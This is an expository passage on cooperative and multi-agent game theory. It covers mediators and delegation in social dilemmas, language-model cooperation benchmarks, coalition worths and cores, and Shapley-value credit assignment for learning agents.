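In the prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a mediator that only maximised its delegators' total payoff, they delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate when both had delegated (98%) and almost never otherwise. It needed no constraints, because when both agents delegate, no outsider is left to exploit their cooperation.

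With three agents, one can gain by staying out while the other two delegate to a mediator. In the public goods game, each agent can contribute one unit, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each agent gains 1. A mediator with two delegators does best for them by contributing both units, which gives each of them 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 and gives the outsider 4/3. Since the outsider would get only 1 by joining, it stays out. The encouragement constraint removes this incentive by making the mediator contribute with probability 3/4 when it has two delegators. The outsider's expected reward then falls to 1, so it no longer gains by staying out. The trained mediator learned a probability of 0.77.

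The table shows rewards as a percentage of the maximum, with the share of agents that delegated in brackets.

| Agents | Contributions multiplied by | No mediator | Mediator that maximises the total | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1% | 65% (66%) | 89% (92%) |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1% (16%) | 83% (96%) |
| 25 | 5 | 0% | 1% (12%) | 82% (93%) |

In the two larger games, each agent received only 0.2 for every unit contributed, so a coalition needed at least six members before contributing raised its total. The mediator that maximised this total averaged fewer than two delegators in the ten-agent game and fewer than three in the 25-agent game, so it hardly ever contributed.

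Agents that delegate can also lose out. Ivanov and colleagues made the prisoner's dilemma asymmetric by letting the second agent sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and the second 0. Mutual cooperation gives 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. The mediator that maximised the total chose the sacrifice, and the second agent stopped delegating. Under the constraints, the best policy is to choose cooperation half the time and sacrifice the other half. The second agent then expects 1, as much as it would get by refusing, and the total is 4.5. The trained mediator chose cooperation 60% of the time and achieved a total of about 4.35, with both agents delegating at least 98% of the time. Both totals are below the 5 that a controller could impose without the agents' consent.

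Longer commitments can reduce this loss. An agent delegates for k steps at a time, called the commitment window, and the constraints need to hold only on average over that window. In a two-step game, mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 in the first step and 2 in the second, while defection gives it 0 in both. This agent delegated 1% of the time in the first step when it could decide at each step, and 99% of the time when it had to decide once for both steps.

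The window also matters in a ten-turn version of the public goods game, in which three agents can contribute half of what they own each turn and carry their holdings forward. With k = 1, the mediators reached 15% of the maximum without constraints and 48% with them. With k = 10, they reached 96% and 99%. The longer window helps because contributions compound, so joining leaves an agent worse off after one turn but better off after ten. An agent that starts with 1 unit has 1.67 after the first turn if only the other two contribute and 1.5 if all three do. After ten turns, it has 15.7 if it stays out every turn and 57.7 if it joins.

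These games are small, and the researchers chose them because the best outcome was already known. They didn't try to protect the mediator against groups that withdraw together, since the number of groups to check grows exponentially.

### A mediator without threats

A threat to punish agents that don't delegate works only if it rarely has to be carried out. While agents are still learning, some will refuse to delegate, and a mediator that punishes them may also hurt the agents that did delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a booking platform that punishes one diner for choosing a restaurant independently by sending everybody else to that restaurant.

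With an alternative, the Pareto Mediator, each agent submits an action and chooses whether to delegate. If at least two agents delegate, the mediator calculates what each would get from the submitted actions. It then chooses actions for the delegators that give them the highest total payoff without making any of them worse off than that, holding the other agents' actions fixed. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, if both agents submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator will have them cooperate.

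With two agents, delegating an action is never worse than taking it directly. If the other agent doesn't delegate, the result is the same either way. If it does, the mediator guarantees at least the reward the agent would have got by acting directly. McAleer and colleagues also prove that when both agents delegate in a pure-strategy equilibrium (one without randomising), their total reward is at least as high as in any pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game.

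Neither guarantee extends to three agents. If the mediator never threatens anyone, one agent can free-ride by staying out while the other two delegate. In the market example, suppose all three sellers submit 3 units. If all delegate, the mediator can cut sales to 2 each, and each seller earns 12. If one stays out and sells its 3 units, the mediator cuts the other two sellers' combined sales to 4.5, and the outsider earns 13.5.

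McAleer and colleagues compared the Pareto Mediator with a punishing mediator in simulations with learning agents. In random games with two agents and two actions each, the punishing mediator did about as well as the Pareto Mediator, but it did worse by comparison as the number of agents or actions grew. In a game where two agents must keep a river clean so that apples will grow, the agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time but never learned to delegate to the punishing one.

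One test of the Pareto Mediator used a restaurant game based on Yelp reviews, in which the platform had only the diners' predicted ratings. When these matched the diners' real tastes, the mediator did almost as well as a planner that assigned every diner to a restaurant. When private tastes mattered more than the ratings, the mediator did much better than the planner, because diners could ignore it. A right of refusal therefore helps the group as well as the individual if the controller may be wrong about what its members want.

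### Language-model agents that design their own mediators

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models would delegate. They used six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points, and neutral labels such as "A0" replaced the names of the actions. The models played four games:

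- The prisoner's dilemma described above, with 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for the cooperator.
- A public goods game with three players, in which contributions grow by half before the players share them equally.
- The traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the lower seller gets its price plus 2 and the other gets that same price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
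- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

In the mediation condition, the agents designed the mediator. Each proposed a plan that specified one action for every possible number of delegators. The agents voted for the plans they approved of, and the plan with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or act for itself.

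Tewolde and colleagues prove that this procedure can support cooperation. For any equilibrium of the original game and any outcome that everyone prefers to it, a mediator can play the better outcome if all agents delegate and the old equilibrium strategies otherwise. If every agent proposes this mediator, approves only it and delegates only to it, no agent can gain by deviating at any stage, because a deviation leads at best to the old equilibrium. Unlike Monderer and Tennenholtz's result, this one doesn't require symmetry, but it also doesn't guarantee the highest total payoff. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the experiment had to test whether agents would actually cooperate.

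The researchers compared mediation with three alternatives. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners but saw each new partner's record, with or without the records of that partner's earlier opponents. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their actions. The table gives the average points per player across all combinations of models. In the last two columns, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

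| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0% | |
| None | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 32% | |
| Reputation, wider record | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 23% | |
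| Mediation | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone cooperates | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 | 100% | |

Without a mechanism, every model defected nearly all the time except GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, or a fifth of the time in the public goods game. With mediation, the two Gemini versions and Claude each reached about 86% on the same scale, GPT-5.2 reached 76%, Qwen 58% and GPT-4o 24%. Poor proposals were part of the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate, but the share was about 22% lower in the other two games. The weaker models also often failed to delegate to a good mediator. In some cases, GPT-4o's written reasoning correctly identified one action as best, but the model still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

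For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that starts with equal shares of the six models and shifts towards those that score better, over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this selection removes the more cooperative models, and the average falls from 7% to 2%. With mediation, it removes the models that fail to delegate, and cooperation becomes complete. The models themselves don't learn. The simulation shows what would happen if users kept switching to the model that earned them the most, and it suggests that cooperation would last with mediation but not if it relied on goodwill alone. The payoffs used in the simulation come from only three runs of each combination of models.

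### Contracts instead of delegation

Under a contract, agents still choose their own actions, but their payoffs change. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents sign a contract that makes a defector pay the other agent 2 points. An agent then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. In the mediated game, an agent has to consider whether the other will delegate, but once both have signed this contract, cooperating is obviously the right choice. This may explain why the weaker models coped better with contracts than with mediators.

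Contracts need rewards that agents can transfer and someone to enforce the payments. They can also make some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this condition.

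Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, found a much larger gap in the opposite direction. They had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents barter three goods over 200 rounds, and gradually added up to 16 programs that always cheated. An agent could take the other side's goods without delivering its own, unless both had delegated the trade to a mediator. The honest agents' total reward was 1,556 with mediation, 1,209 with communication alone and 1,130 with contracts. Agents rejected or ignored many of the contracts offered to them, and broke 21% of those that came due despite a penalty. Ng and Shen blame the number of steps a contract required.

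Each condition ran only once, with one model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The two studies also set up contracts differently. CoopEval's agents voted on one contract for a single decision, whereas the traders had to negotiate a new contract for each exchange and could break it after signing. Delegating a trade took one action and involved no contract that could be broken later.

### Can agents trust the mediator?

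All these results assume the mediator follows its policy, and most also assume agents know the policy before they delegate. Both assumptions hold in CoopEval by design, because its mediator for two agents is a list of two actions that every agent can read and the experimenters' program carries out. Ng and Shen's mediator is neutral and charges no fee. A commercial operator might not be neutral and might charge a fee, as the sales platform does by taking a share of revenue. McAleer and colleagues point out that central control also concentrates power and gives attackers a single target.

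Agents can judge a mediator by its results. The agents that Ivanov and colleagues trained never saw the mediator's policy, a neural network they couldn't have read. They learned from their own rewards whether to delegate. This protects agents that delegate often and can leave soon after things go wrong, but a mediator could still behave well many times and then betray them when the stakes are high. The need to leave quickly is also a reason against long commitment windows, which give a good mediator more room to help but also give a bad one more time to do harm.

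A designer could instead give the mediator less power. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) studies mediators that only suggest actions. Agents can opt out, misreport their situation or ignore the advice, so they risk much less by taking part. But as Tewolde and colleagues note, advice alone can't solve a prisoner's dilemma.

Agents might also do without a third party by running the mediator's procedure among themselves. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) examines when players can replace a mediator by exchanging messages with one another, even if some of them collude and others behave maliciously. The mediator in that work only exchanges messages with the players, who then act for themselves, so a protocol that replaces it can't make an agent carry out the agreed action. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggested that cryptography might enforce the action, and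 Ivanov and colleagues leave the idea to future work.

Agents that expect to meet again may not need a mediator. In CoopEval, repeated play brought the population to 99% of full cooperation after selection, without a third party or binding commitments. Before selection, repeated play reached 59% and mediation reached 70%, so a mediator is most useful when agents meet once or when some of them play badly.

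## What is a coalition worth when other groups react to it?

The market mediator described above kept its three sellers because it had a plan in case one withdrew. How much a seller can demand for staying depends on what the others would do if it left.

### A table of worths

Cooperative game theory usually replaces a game with a table that gives each coalition S one number, its worth v(S), which is the total reward its members can secure by acting together. This table, called a characteristic function, has 7 entries for three agents and 1,023 for ten. It leaves out the strategies that produce these rewards.

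The table's main use is to test whether all the agents could stay together. Let N be the set of all agents and x_i the share that agent i receives. A division of the total is in the core if

x₁ + … + xₙ = v(N), and the shares of the members of S add up to at least v(S), for every coalition S.

If a coalition's shares added up to less than its worth, its members could leave and divide the larger amount among themselves.

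Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked mainly with zero-sum games. They assumed that whenever a coalition forms, everyone else forms a rival coalition, which makes any game a contest between two sides. Suppose three agents each name one of the others. If two name each other, they take 1 from the third and share it. Otherwise nobody gains or loses. A pair is worth 1 because it can guarantee itself that much, a single agent is worth −1 because it can't stop the other two from taking 1 from it, and all three together are worth 0. In such a contest, the outsiders gain exactly what the coalition loses, so if they pursue their own interests, they will also do the coalition as much harm as they can.

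This reasoning fails when both sides can gain or lose together. For those games, von Neumann and Morgenstern added an imaginary player that loses whatever the real players gain, which makes the total payoff zero again. Chan reports that this device never caught on. Later theorists instead made explicit assumptions about what the outsiders would do.

### Four assumptions about the outsiders

Two of the assumptions are hostile. Let u(x, y) be the coalition's total reward when its members play x and the outsiders play y. The α and β worths are

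v_α(S) = max over x of min over y of u(x, y),

v_β(S) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

Under α, the coalition chooses first and the outsiders then do it as much harm as they can. Under β, the outsiders choose first and the coalition then chooses its best reply. In the earlier coin game, a pair wins 1 if its members match each other and differ from their opponent. If nobody can randomise, the pair is worth 0 under α, because the opponent can copy its choice, and 1 under β, because the pair can see the opponent's choice and pick the other side. If the pair shares a coin and neither side sees the result of the other's toss, the pair is worth 1/2 under both α and β.

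The other two assumptions, which Hart and Kurz introduced in 1983, let the outsiders pursue their own interests. The outsiders split into single agents under γ and stay together as one coalition under δ. A coalition's worth is then its reward in the resulting equilibrium. *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, by Chander and Tulkens, applies the γ assumption to countries negotiating over pollution that crosses borders.

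The assumptions lead to very different cores in the three-seller market. The table includes a variant of γ in which the departing coalition commits to a quantity before the others choose theirs.

| What a departing coalition expects | Worth of one seller | Worth of a pair | Worth of all three | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The others do their worst (α or β) | 0 | 0 | 36 | Any division without negative shares |
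| The others split up (γ) | 9 | 16 | 36 | Any division that gives each seller at least 9 |
| The others split up and choose second | 12 | 18 | 36 | Only 12 each |
| The others stay together (δ) | 16 | 16 | 36 | Empty |

Under α, a seller would have to accept any share, even 0, because the other two could flood the market. But if the seller kept selling 3 units and the others together sold 12, the net price would be −3, so the seller would lose 9 and the others would lose 36. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, see no reason why outsiders should behave in such a "bloodthirsty fashion". Their example has two sellers. With two sellers in the market here, the α-core would include a split of 1 and 35, although the seller offered 1 could break off talks and earn 16 by competing.

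Under γ, equal shares of 12 are in the core, since a seller that leaves alone would get 9 instead of 12, and a pair that leaves would get 16 instead of 24. Equal shares are in the core for any number of sellers. With n sellers, a departing coalition of s faces n − s separate rivals and earns 144/(n − s + 2)², while its members' equal shares total 36s/n. The shares are at least as large if s(n − s + 2)² ≥ 4n. As s increases from 1 to n, the left side rises and then falls, so it is lowest at s = 1 or s = n. Its values there are (n + 1)² and 4n, and neither is less than 4n. Chan states that the γ-core is also non-empty when costs differ, as long as every cartel would still sell something in every grouping.

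Under δ, each seller could earn 16 by leaving, but matching that for all three would take 48, and they have only 36 to divide. Chan shows that the δ-core is empty for more than two firms if their costs are close together. Large differences in cost can make it non-empty. Suppose two of the three sellers have unit costs 3 higher than the third's. By leaving, the low-cost seller would earn 25, and each high-cost seller would earn 4 against a pair that includes the low-cost seller. These amounts add up to 33. The three together can still earn 36 by letting the low-cost seller supply everything, so a division such as 26, 5 and 5 is in the core.

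### Which assumption fits?

One way to test an assumption about how outsiders react is to check whether they would want to react that way. *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (Ray and Vohra, 1999) applies this test to this market. After one seller leaves, the remaining pair earns 16, so at least one of its members gets no more than 8. That member could get 9 by leaving too. The pair will therefore break up if it can, and the first seller will end up with 9, as γ assumes.

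The second example supports δ. Three agents get 1 each if they provide a public good together. If one leaves, the other two get 0.25 each if they continue and nothing if they split up. They therefore continue, and the agent that left gets 2. The original total of 3 can't be divided so that each agent gets 2, so at least one would gain by leaving.

In both examples, the remaining members are free to leave, but agents whose owner has put them under a controller may not be. If the pair's controller keeps control of both sellers regardless of what they prefer, it will sell 4 units and the seller that left will earn 16, as under δ.

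The controller's owner may also be able to program its response in advance, which weakens the objection that nobody would carry out a threat that also hurts them. The mediator's plan to sell 3 units for each remaining seller limits the departing seller to 9, the γ figure, even though the other two still share a controller. A mediator programmed to sell 12 units after any departure would limit that seller to 0, the α figure. The worth of 16 applies when the controller can choose again after the departure. An agent deciding whether to leave therefore needs to know who would remain under the controller and whether the controller can change its policy.

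### A worth for every grouping

Instead of picking one assumption, we can record a coalition's worth under each possible grouping of the outsiders. Thrall and Lucas introduced this larger table, the partition function, in 1963. It gives a worth v(S, π) to each coalition S within each coalition structure π that contains it. Each entry is the coalition's equilibrium reward in the composite game for that structure. For three equal-cost sellers, the entries are:

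| Coalition | The other sellers | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| One seller | Separate | 9 |
| One seller | Together | 16 |
| A pair | One seller | 16 |
| All three | None | 36 |

For three sellers, the partition function has 10 entries if each seller and each pair is counted separately, while the characteristic function has 7. For ten agents, the counts are 562,595 and 1,023.

A game has externalities if some coalition's worth changes when the agents outside it regroup. The externality in the market is positive, because a seller's worth rises from 9 to 16 when the other two merge. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2018) gives an example of a negative externality, in which some smartphone makers agree on a common operating system and take customers from their competitors.

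With negative externalities, γ becomes the optimistic assumption and δ the pessimistic one. In the first section's contest between two pairs, each pair's cooperation hurt the other. A pair with a controller gets a total of 2 if the other two agents act separately and −6 if they have a controller of their own. All four agents together can get at most −4. Under γ, each pair expects the other two agents to act separately and so demands a total of 2. The four agents cannot meet both demands, so the core is empty. Under δ, the core includes an equal split of −1 per agent, because no coalition could do better by leaving.

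A partition function still omits some things that affect a coalition's worth. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, point out that externalities enter it only through the grouping, not through the outsiders' particular actions, and that its values already depend on an equilibrium concept. It also leaves out history. If a controller treats a former member more harshly than a seller that never joined, a seller's worth under the same grouping depends on whether it used to be a member.

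### When is the core non-empty?

For a characteristic function, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the exact condition for a non-empty core in the 1960s. It can be described with agents who each divide a day among several coalitions. A coalition operates only while all its members are present, and if it operates for half the day, it earns half its worth. The core is non-empty exactly when no such schedule earns more in total than all the agents would earn by spending the whole day together.

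The condition must hold if a core division exists. In such a division, each coalition's members together receive at least its worth. We can multiply both amounts by the fraction of the day for which the coalition operates, then add up over all coalitions. Each agent's fractions sum to 1, so the shares add up to v(N), and the timetable can't earn more than that. The proof of the converse uses linear programming.

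In the naming game, each of the three pairs can operate for half the day and earn 1/2, for a total of 1.5. The coalition of all three agents is worth 0, so the core is empty. The market fails the test under δ because three sellers working alone all day would earn 48. Under γ, the sellers would earn 27 working alone, 25 as a pair and a single seller, and 24 as three half-time pairs, none of which exceeds 36.

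A partition function has no single core, because the core depends on how a departing coalition expects the other groups to react. Choosing an assumption about that reaction turns the partition function back into a characteristic function, whose core can then be tested.

### When is one number per coalition enough?

If there are no externalities, a coalition doesn't need to predict how the outsiders will regroup. An example is two robot fleets that work in separate buildings and never compete for anything. Ray and Vohra's 2013 survey gives the example of an exchange economy in which traders who leave can still trade their own goods among themselves.

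The survey also includes zero-sum games. That is right for two sides, but with three or more, the grouping can matter even if the total is always zero. In the naming game, a single agent loses 1 if the other two act together, but if all three choose at random, each has an expected payoff of 0.

Whether a market has externalities can depend on its rules. Chan shows this by letting firms set prices instead of quantities, so that buyers go to the cheapest seller. In the example market, where all costs are equal, any two rival coalitions would undercut each other until the net price reached zero. Every coalition except the one with all three sellers is then worth 0, however the others are grouped. These values are the same as under α, but here they result from ordinary competition, and a seller that left really would earn nothing.

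*Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) studies agents that consider only the immediate result of leaving a coalition. It finds that with externalities there is often no stable grouping. The market has this problem if a departing seller considers only the moment right after it leaves, when the other two are still together, and so expects 16.

### Which tables could come from a game?

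A researcher may want to start with a table of worths without specifying the game behind it. Chan asks when this is legitimate, meaning when some game has equilibria between coalitions that produce exactly the worths in the table. Chan's theorems cover superadditive tables, in which merging two coalitions never lowers their combined worth if the other coalitions stay unchanged.

| Type of table | Gain from any merger | Solution concept that produces it |
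|---|---|---|
| Partition function | Positive | Nash equilibrium |
| Partition function | Positive | Rationalizability |
| Characteristic function | Positive or zero | Nash equilibrium |
| Partition function | Positive or zero | Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium |

Rationalizability requires only that players are rational and expect one another to be. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that still holds when players have a small chance of making mistakes.

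The proof constructs a game in which each agent names a coalition that includes it. An agent's choice is "matched" if every member of the coalition it names also names that coalition. Unmatched agents pay a large penalty, and matched agents get a bonus whenever someone else is unmatched. If everyone is matched, the named coalitions form a complete coalition structure, and each coalition's members share its worth equally. For two agents that are worth 0 each alone and 4 together, one version of the game is:

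| | Agent 2 names itself | Agent 2 names the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 names itself | 0, 0 | 3, −4 |
| Agent 1 names the pair | −4, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by naming itself, whatever the other does, so two separate agents both name themselves and get 0 each. A controller running both has them name the pair, and they get 4 in total.

With more agents, a coalition still does best when all its members name it, whatever the outsiders do. If some members' choices were unmatched, they would incur the penalty. If the members split into smaller matched groups, those groups' worths would add up to less than the coalition's when every merger brings a gain. Each coalition structure therefore has exactly one equilibrium, with the worths in the table.

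If a merger brings no gain, a coalition is indifferent between naming itself and naming its parts, so there may be several equilibria. The choice can affect outsiders' rewards in a partition function, though not in a characteristic function. The last theorem therefore uses trembling-hand perfection to select one equilibrium.

Superadditivity is a stronger condition than Chan suggests. Chan calls it a minimal property because the members of a merged coalition can always go on doing what they did before. But outsiders may respond to the merger. In the market, the third seller does, and merging the other two cuts their combined reward from 18 to 16. The market's partition function is therefore not superadditive, and neither is the one Chan derives for cartels with nearly equal costs. Both come from games, so a partition function can come from a game without being superadditive, but the theorems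 don't cover these two.

The theorems show only that some game would produce a given table. To find the worths for two actual delivery fleets, one would still have to solve the contest between their controllers.

### When a game has several equilibria

The contest may have more than one equilibrium, so solving it may not give a single answer. In the game from Subramanian and colleagues in which a pair faces an outsider, the pair's controller gets 6 and the outsider gets 1 in one equilibrium. In another, the controller gets 4 and the outsider gets 2. In a third, both sides randomise, and on average the pair gets 2.4 and the outsider gets 2/3. The pair's worth could therefore be 6, 4 or 2.4.

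The choice affects whether the three agents can agree to stay together. They can get at most 7 in total, so if the pair expects 6 from competing and the outsider expects 2, no division will satisfy both. Each expectation is reasonable by itself, but the two come from different equilibria.

Chan excludes such games. Ray and Vohra's 1999 paper lets a partition function list a set of possible payoffs for each coalition, which avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves the core test without a single number to use. The α worth doesn't have this problem, because the most a coalition can guarantee itself is always one number. Another approach, which Chan traces to Herbert Scarf's 1971 work, is to look for stable outcomes directly in the original game. A coalition's undefined worth then doesn't matter if the coalition would never form.

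### Coalitions that are unsure how others will regroup

A departing coalition may not know whether the others will split up or stay together. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) defines the coalition's worth as its expected reward, given the probability it assigns to each possible grouping of the others. The γ and δ assumptions are special cases in which the coalition is certain of one grouping.

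In the three-seller market, suppose each seller believes that if it left, the other two would stay together with probability p. A seller's worth on its own is then 9(1 − p) + 16p = 9 + 7p, which is at most 12 when p is at most 3/7 (about 43%). If p is higher, the core is empty. If the sellers have different beliefs, the average probability must be at most 3/7. For example, this condition holds if one seller is certain that the other two would stay together, and so demands 16, while the other two each put the probability at 1/7 and demand 10.

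Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extend this to larger games in which all agents are alike and mergers benefit outsiders. They prove that equal shares are in the core under two conditions. First, in the three-agent game, a single agent must think it unlikely enough that the other two would stay together. Second, each time the number of agents grows from n to n + 1, the worth that a coalition expects from leaving must fall to at most n/(n + 1) of its previous level. The total for all agents never falls when another joins, so an equal share keeps at least n/(n + 1) of its previous value, and leaving never becomes more attractive than staying.

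The second condition requires coalitions to become more pessimistic as the number of agents grows. The table shows how much more pessimistic they must become in the market if a departing seller considers only two possibilities: the other sellers all stay under one controller, or they all separate.

| Sellers | Equal share | Worth if the others separate | Highest probability of the others staying together at which equal shares are in the core |
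|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 43% |
| 4 | 9 | 5.76 | 32% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.19 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.014 | 2% |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos justify the growing pessimism by arguing that outsiders find it harder to coordinate as their number grows. This is plausible for firms that would have to negotiate a new cartel, but less plausible for agents that already share a controller, because the controller may still control the rest after one leaves. With 100 sellers, a seller that believed there was even a 3% chance of the other 99 staying together would expect to earn more by leaving than from an equal share.

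The beliefs don't have to be correct. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos present them as a rule of thumb for coalitions that can't work out what the outsiders would do. Three sellers who each put the probability at one half would demand 12.5 apiece and fail to agree, even if any pair left behind would in fact break up.

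## How should a coalition's reward be divided among its members?

Once a coalition has a policy, it still has to divide what it earns. A member's share of the reward can be a payment, which gives the member or its owner a reason to stay, or a training signal, which measures how much the member's actions contributed so that a learning program can adjust its policy. Payments have to add up to the coalition's reward, but training signals don't, because nobody spends them. A member that can't leave doesn't need to be paid, but it may still need a training signal.

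### Three ways to divide the same reward

Suppose a delivery fleet has three agents. Agent 1 drives the only van, and agents 2 and 3 load it. No agent earns anything alone, and the two loaders earn nothing without the van. Agent 1 and either loader together earn 66, and all three together earn 90. Rival fleets keep their policies fixed whatever these three do, so each coalition has a single worth.

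Equal division gives each agent 30. Agents 1 and 2 then have 60 between them, but they could earn 66 by forming a coalition without agent 3.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, pays agents for what they add. Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it up in steps. Paying each agent the amount that the others would lose without it would give the driver 90 and each of the two loaders 24, a total of 138, which exceeds the coalition's reward of 90. If the agents instead join one at a time, and each receives what it adds to those already there, the payments always total 90. Each agent's payment still depends on the order of joining, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

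| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 66 | 24 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 24 | 66 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 66 | 0 | 24 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 66 | 24 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 52 | 19 | 19 |

For n agents, agent i's Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

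Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with four properties, which Skibski and colleagues list. It divides the whole reward among the agents, gives interchangeable agents equal shares, and gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything. When two games are combined, it also gives each agent the sum of its shares in the separate games. None of these properties addresses whether an agent would want to leave the coalition.

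The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, takes into account whether some members would gain by leaving. A coalition's excess is its worth minus what its members receive, so they would gain by leaving if it is positive. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. If each loader receives b, a loader's excess is 0 − b. The driver and one loader are worth 66 and receive 90 − b, so their excess is 66 − (90 − b) = b − 24. Raising b lowers the loader's excess and raises the pair's, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at b = 12.

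| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Driver and one loader receive | They could earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 66 |
| Shapley value | 52 | 19 | 19 | 71 | 66 |
| Nucleolus | 66 | 12 | 12 | 78 | 66 |

Only equal division gives a pair a reason to leave. The other two divisions are in the core. The nucleolus gives the loaders the smallest shares because each can replace the other, so the driver has a good alternative to keeping both.

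### Credit for agents that learn

Agents that learn as a team often all receive the team's reward as their training signal. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can discourage a good action. Two agents try new actions at once. If the other agent had followed its usual policy, agent 1's action would have raised the team's expected reward by 5, and agent 2's would have lowered it by 5. Together the two actions lower it by 5, so a shared signal of −5 discourages both, including agent 1's good one. Credit assignment is the problem of working out a separate signal for each agent.

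The simplest way to assign credit is to compare the team's score with the score it would have had without a given agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies this to a language model, Qwen3-8B, that plays both a planner, which splits a question into parts, and the workers that look up the answers. A worker's credit is the team's score minus its score with that worker's contribution masked out. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits. The planner and workers are also rewarded for the team's result and for valid tool calls. On four question-answering benchmarks, this method averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for a planner and workers trained on a shared reward and 27.89 for a single trained agent. The reward for tool calls may account for part of the gain.

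The method has "Shapley" in its full name, but it measures only what an agent adds when it joins last, which is why the delivery agents claimed 138. It also gives no credit to two workers who find the same fact, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. The Shapley value would give each worker half the credit, because each comes first in half the joining orders.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines Shapley credit for teams of language models that report lists of findings. A coalition's worth is the score of its members' combined list, so what members learn to report depends on how the task scores a list. If the score is the share of true findings that the team reports, any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score, and members learn to report everything. If a false claim loses c times as many points as a true one gains,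 a member should report a claim only if the probability that it is true is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1. Under the F1 score, which balances missed findings against false ones, the threshold is half the team's current score. For example, a team with an F1 of 0.8 should leave out any claim that is less than 40% likely to be true.

### Shapley credit in games with many steps

*Shapley Q-value* (2019) brought the Shapley value into deep multi-agent learning and tested it on navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks. Its method had difficulty with harder problems, and Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) developed a successor in *SHAQ*.

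They work with what they call a Markov convex game. It extends a characteristic function to games with changing states by giving every coalition a worth in each state, namely the discounted reward it can expect from there. An agent's Markov Shapley value is its average contribution to these worths. SHAQ, short for Shapley Q-learning, learns a value Q_i for each agent and action, and adjusts these values to reduce the error

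R + γ Σ_i max Q_i(s′, ·) − Σ_i δ_i Q_i(s, a_i),

where R is the team's reward and s′ is the next state. The weight δ_i is 1 if agent i took what it considers its best action. Otherwise, a network estimates the weight from ten randomly drawn groups of teammates. If every weight were 1, SHAQ would be the same as an earlier method, VDN, which simply adds up the agents' values. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest value, so the team needs no controller while it acts.

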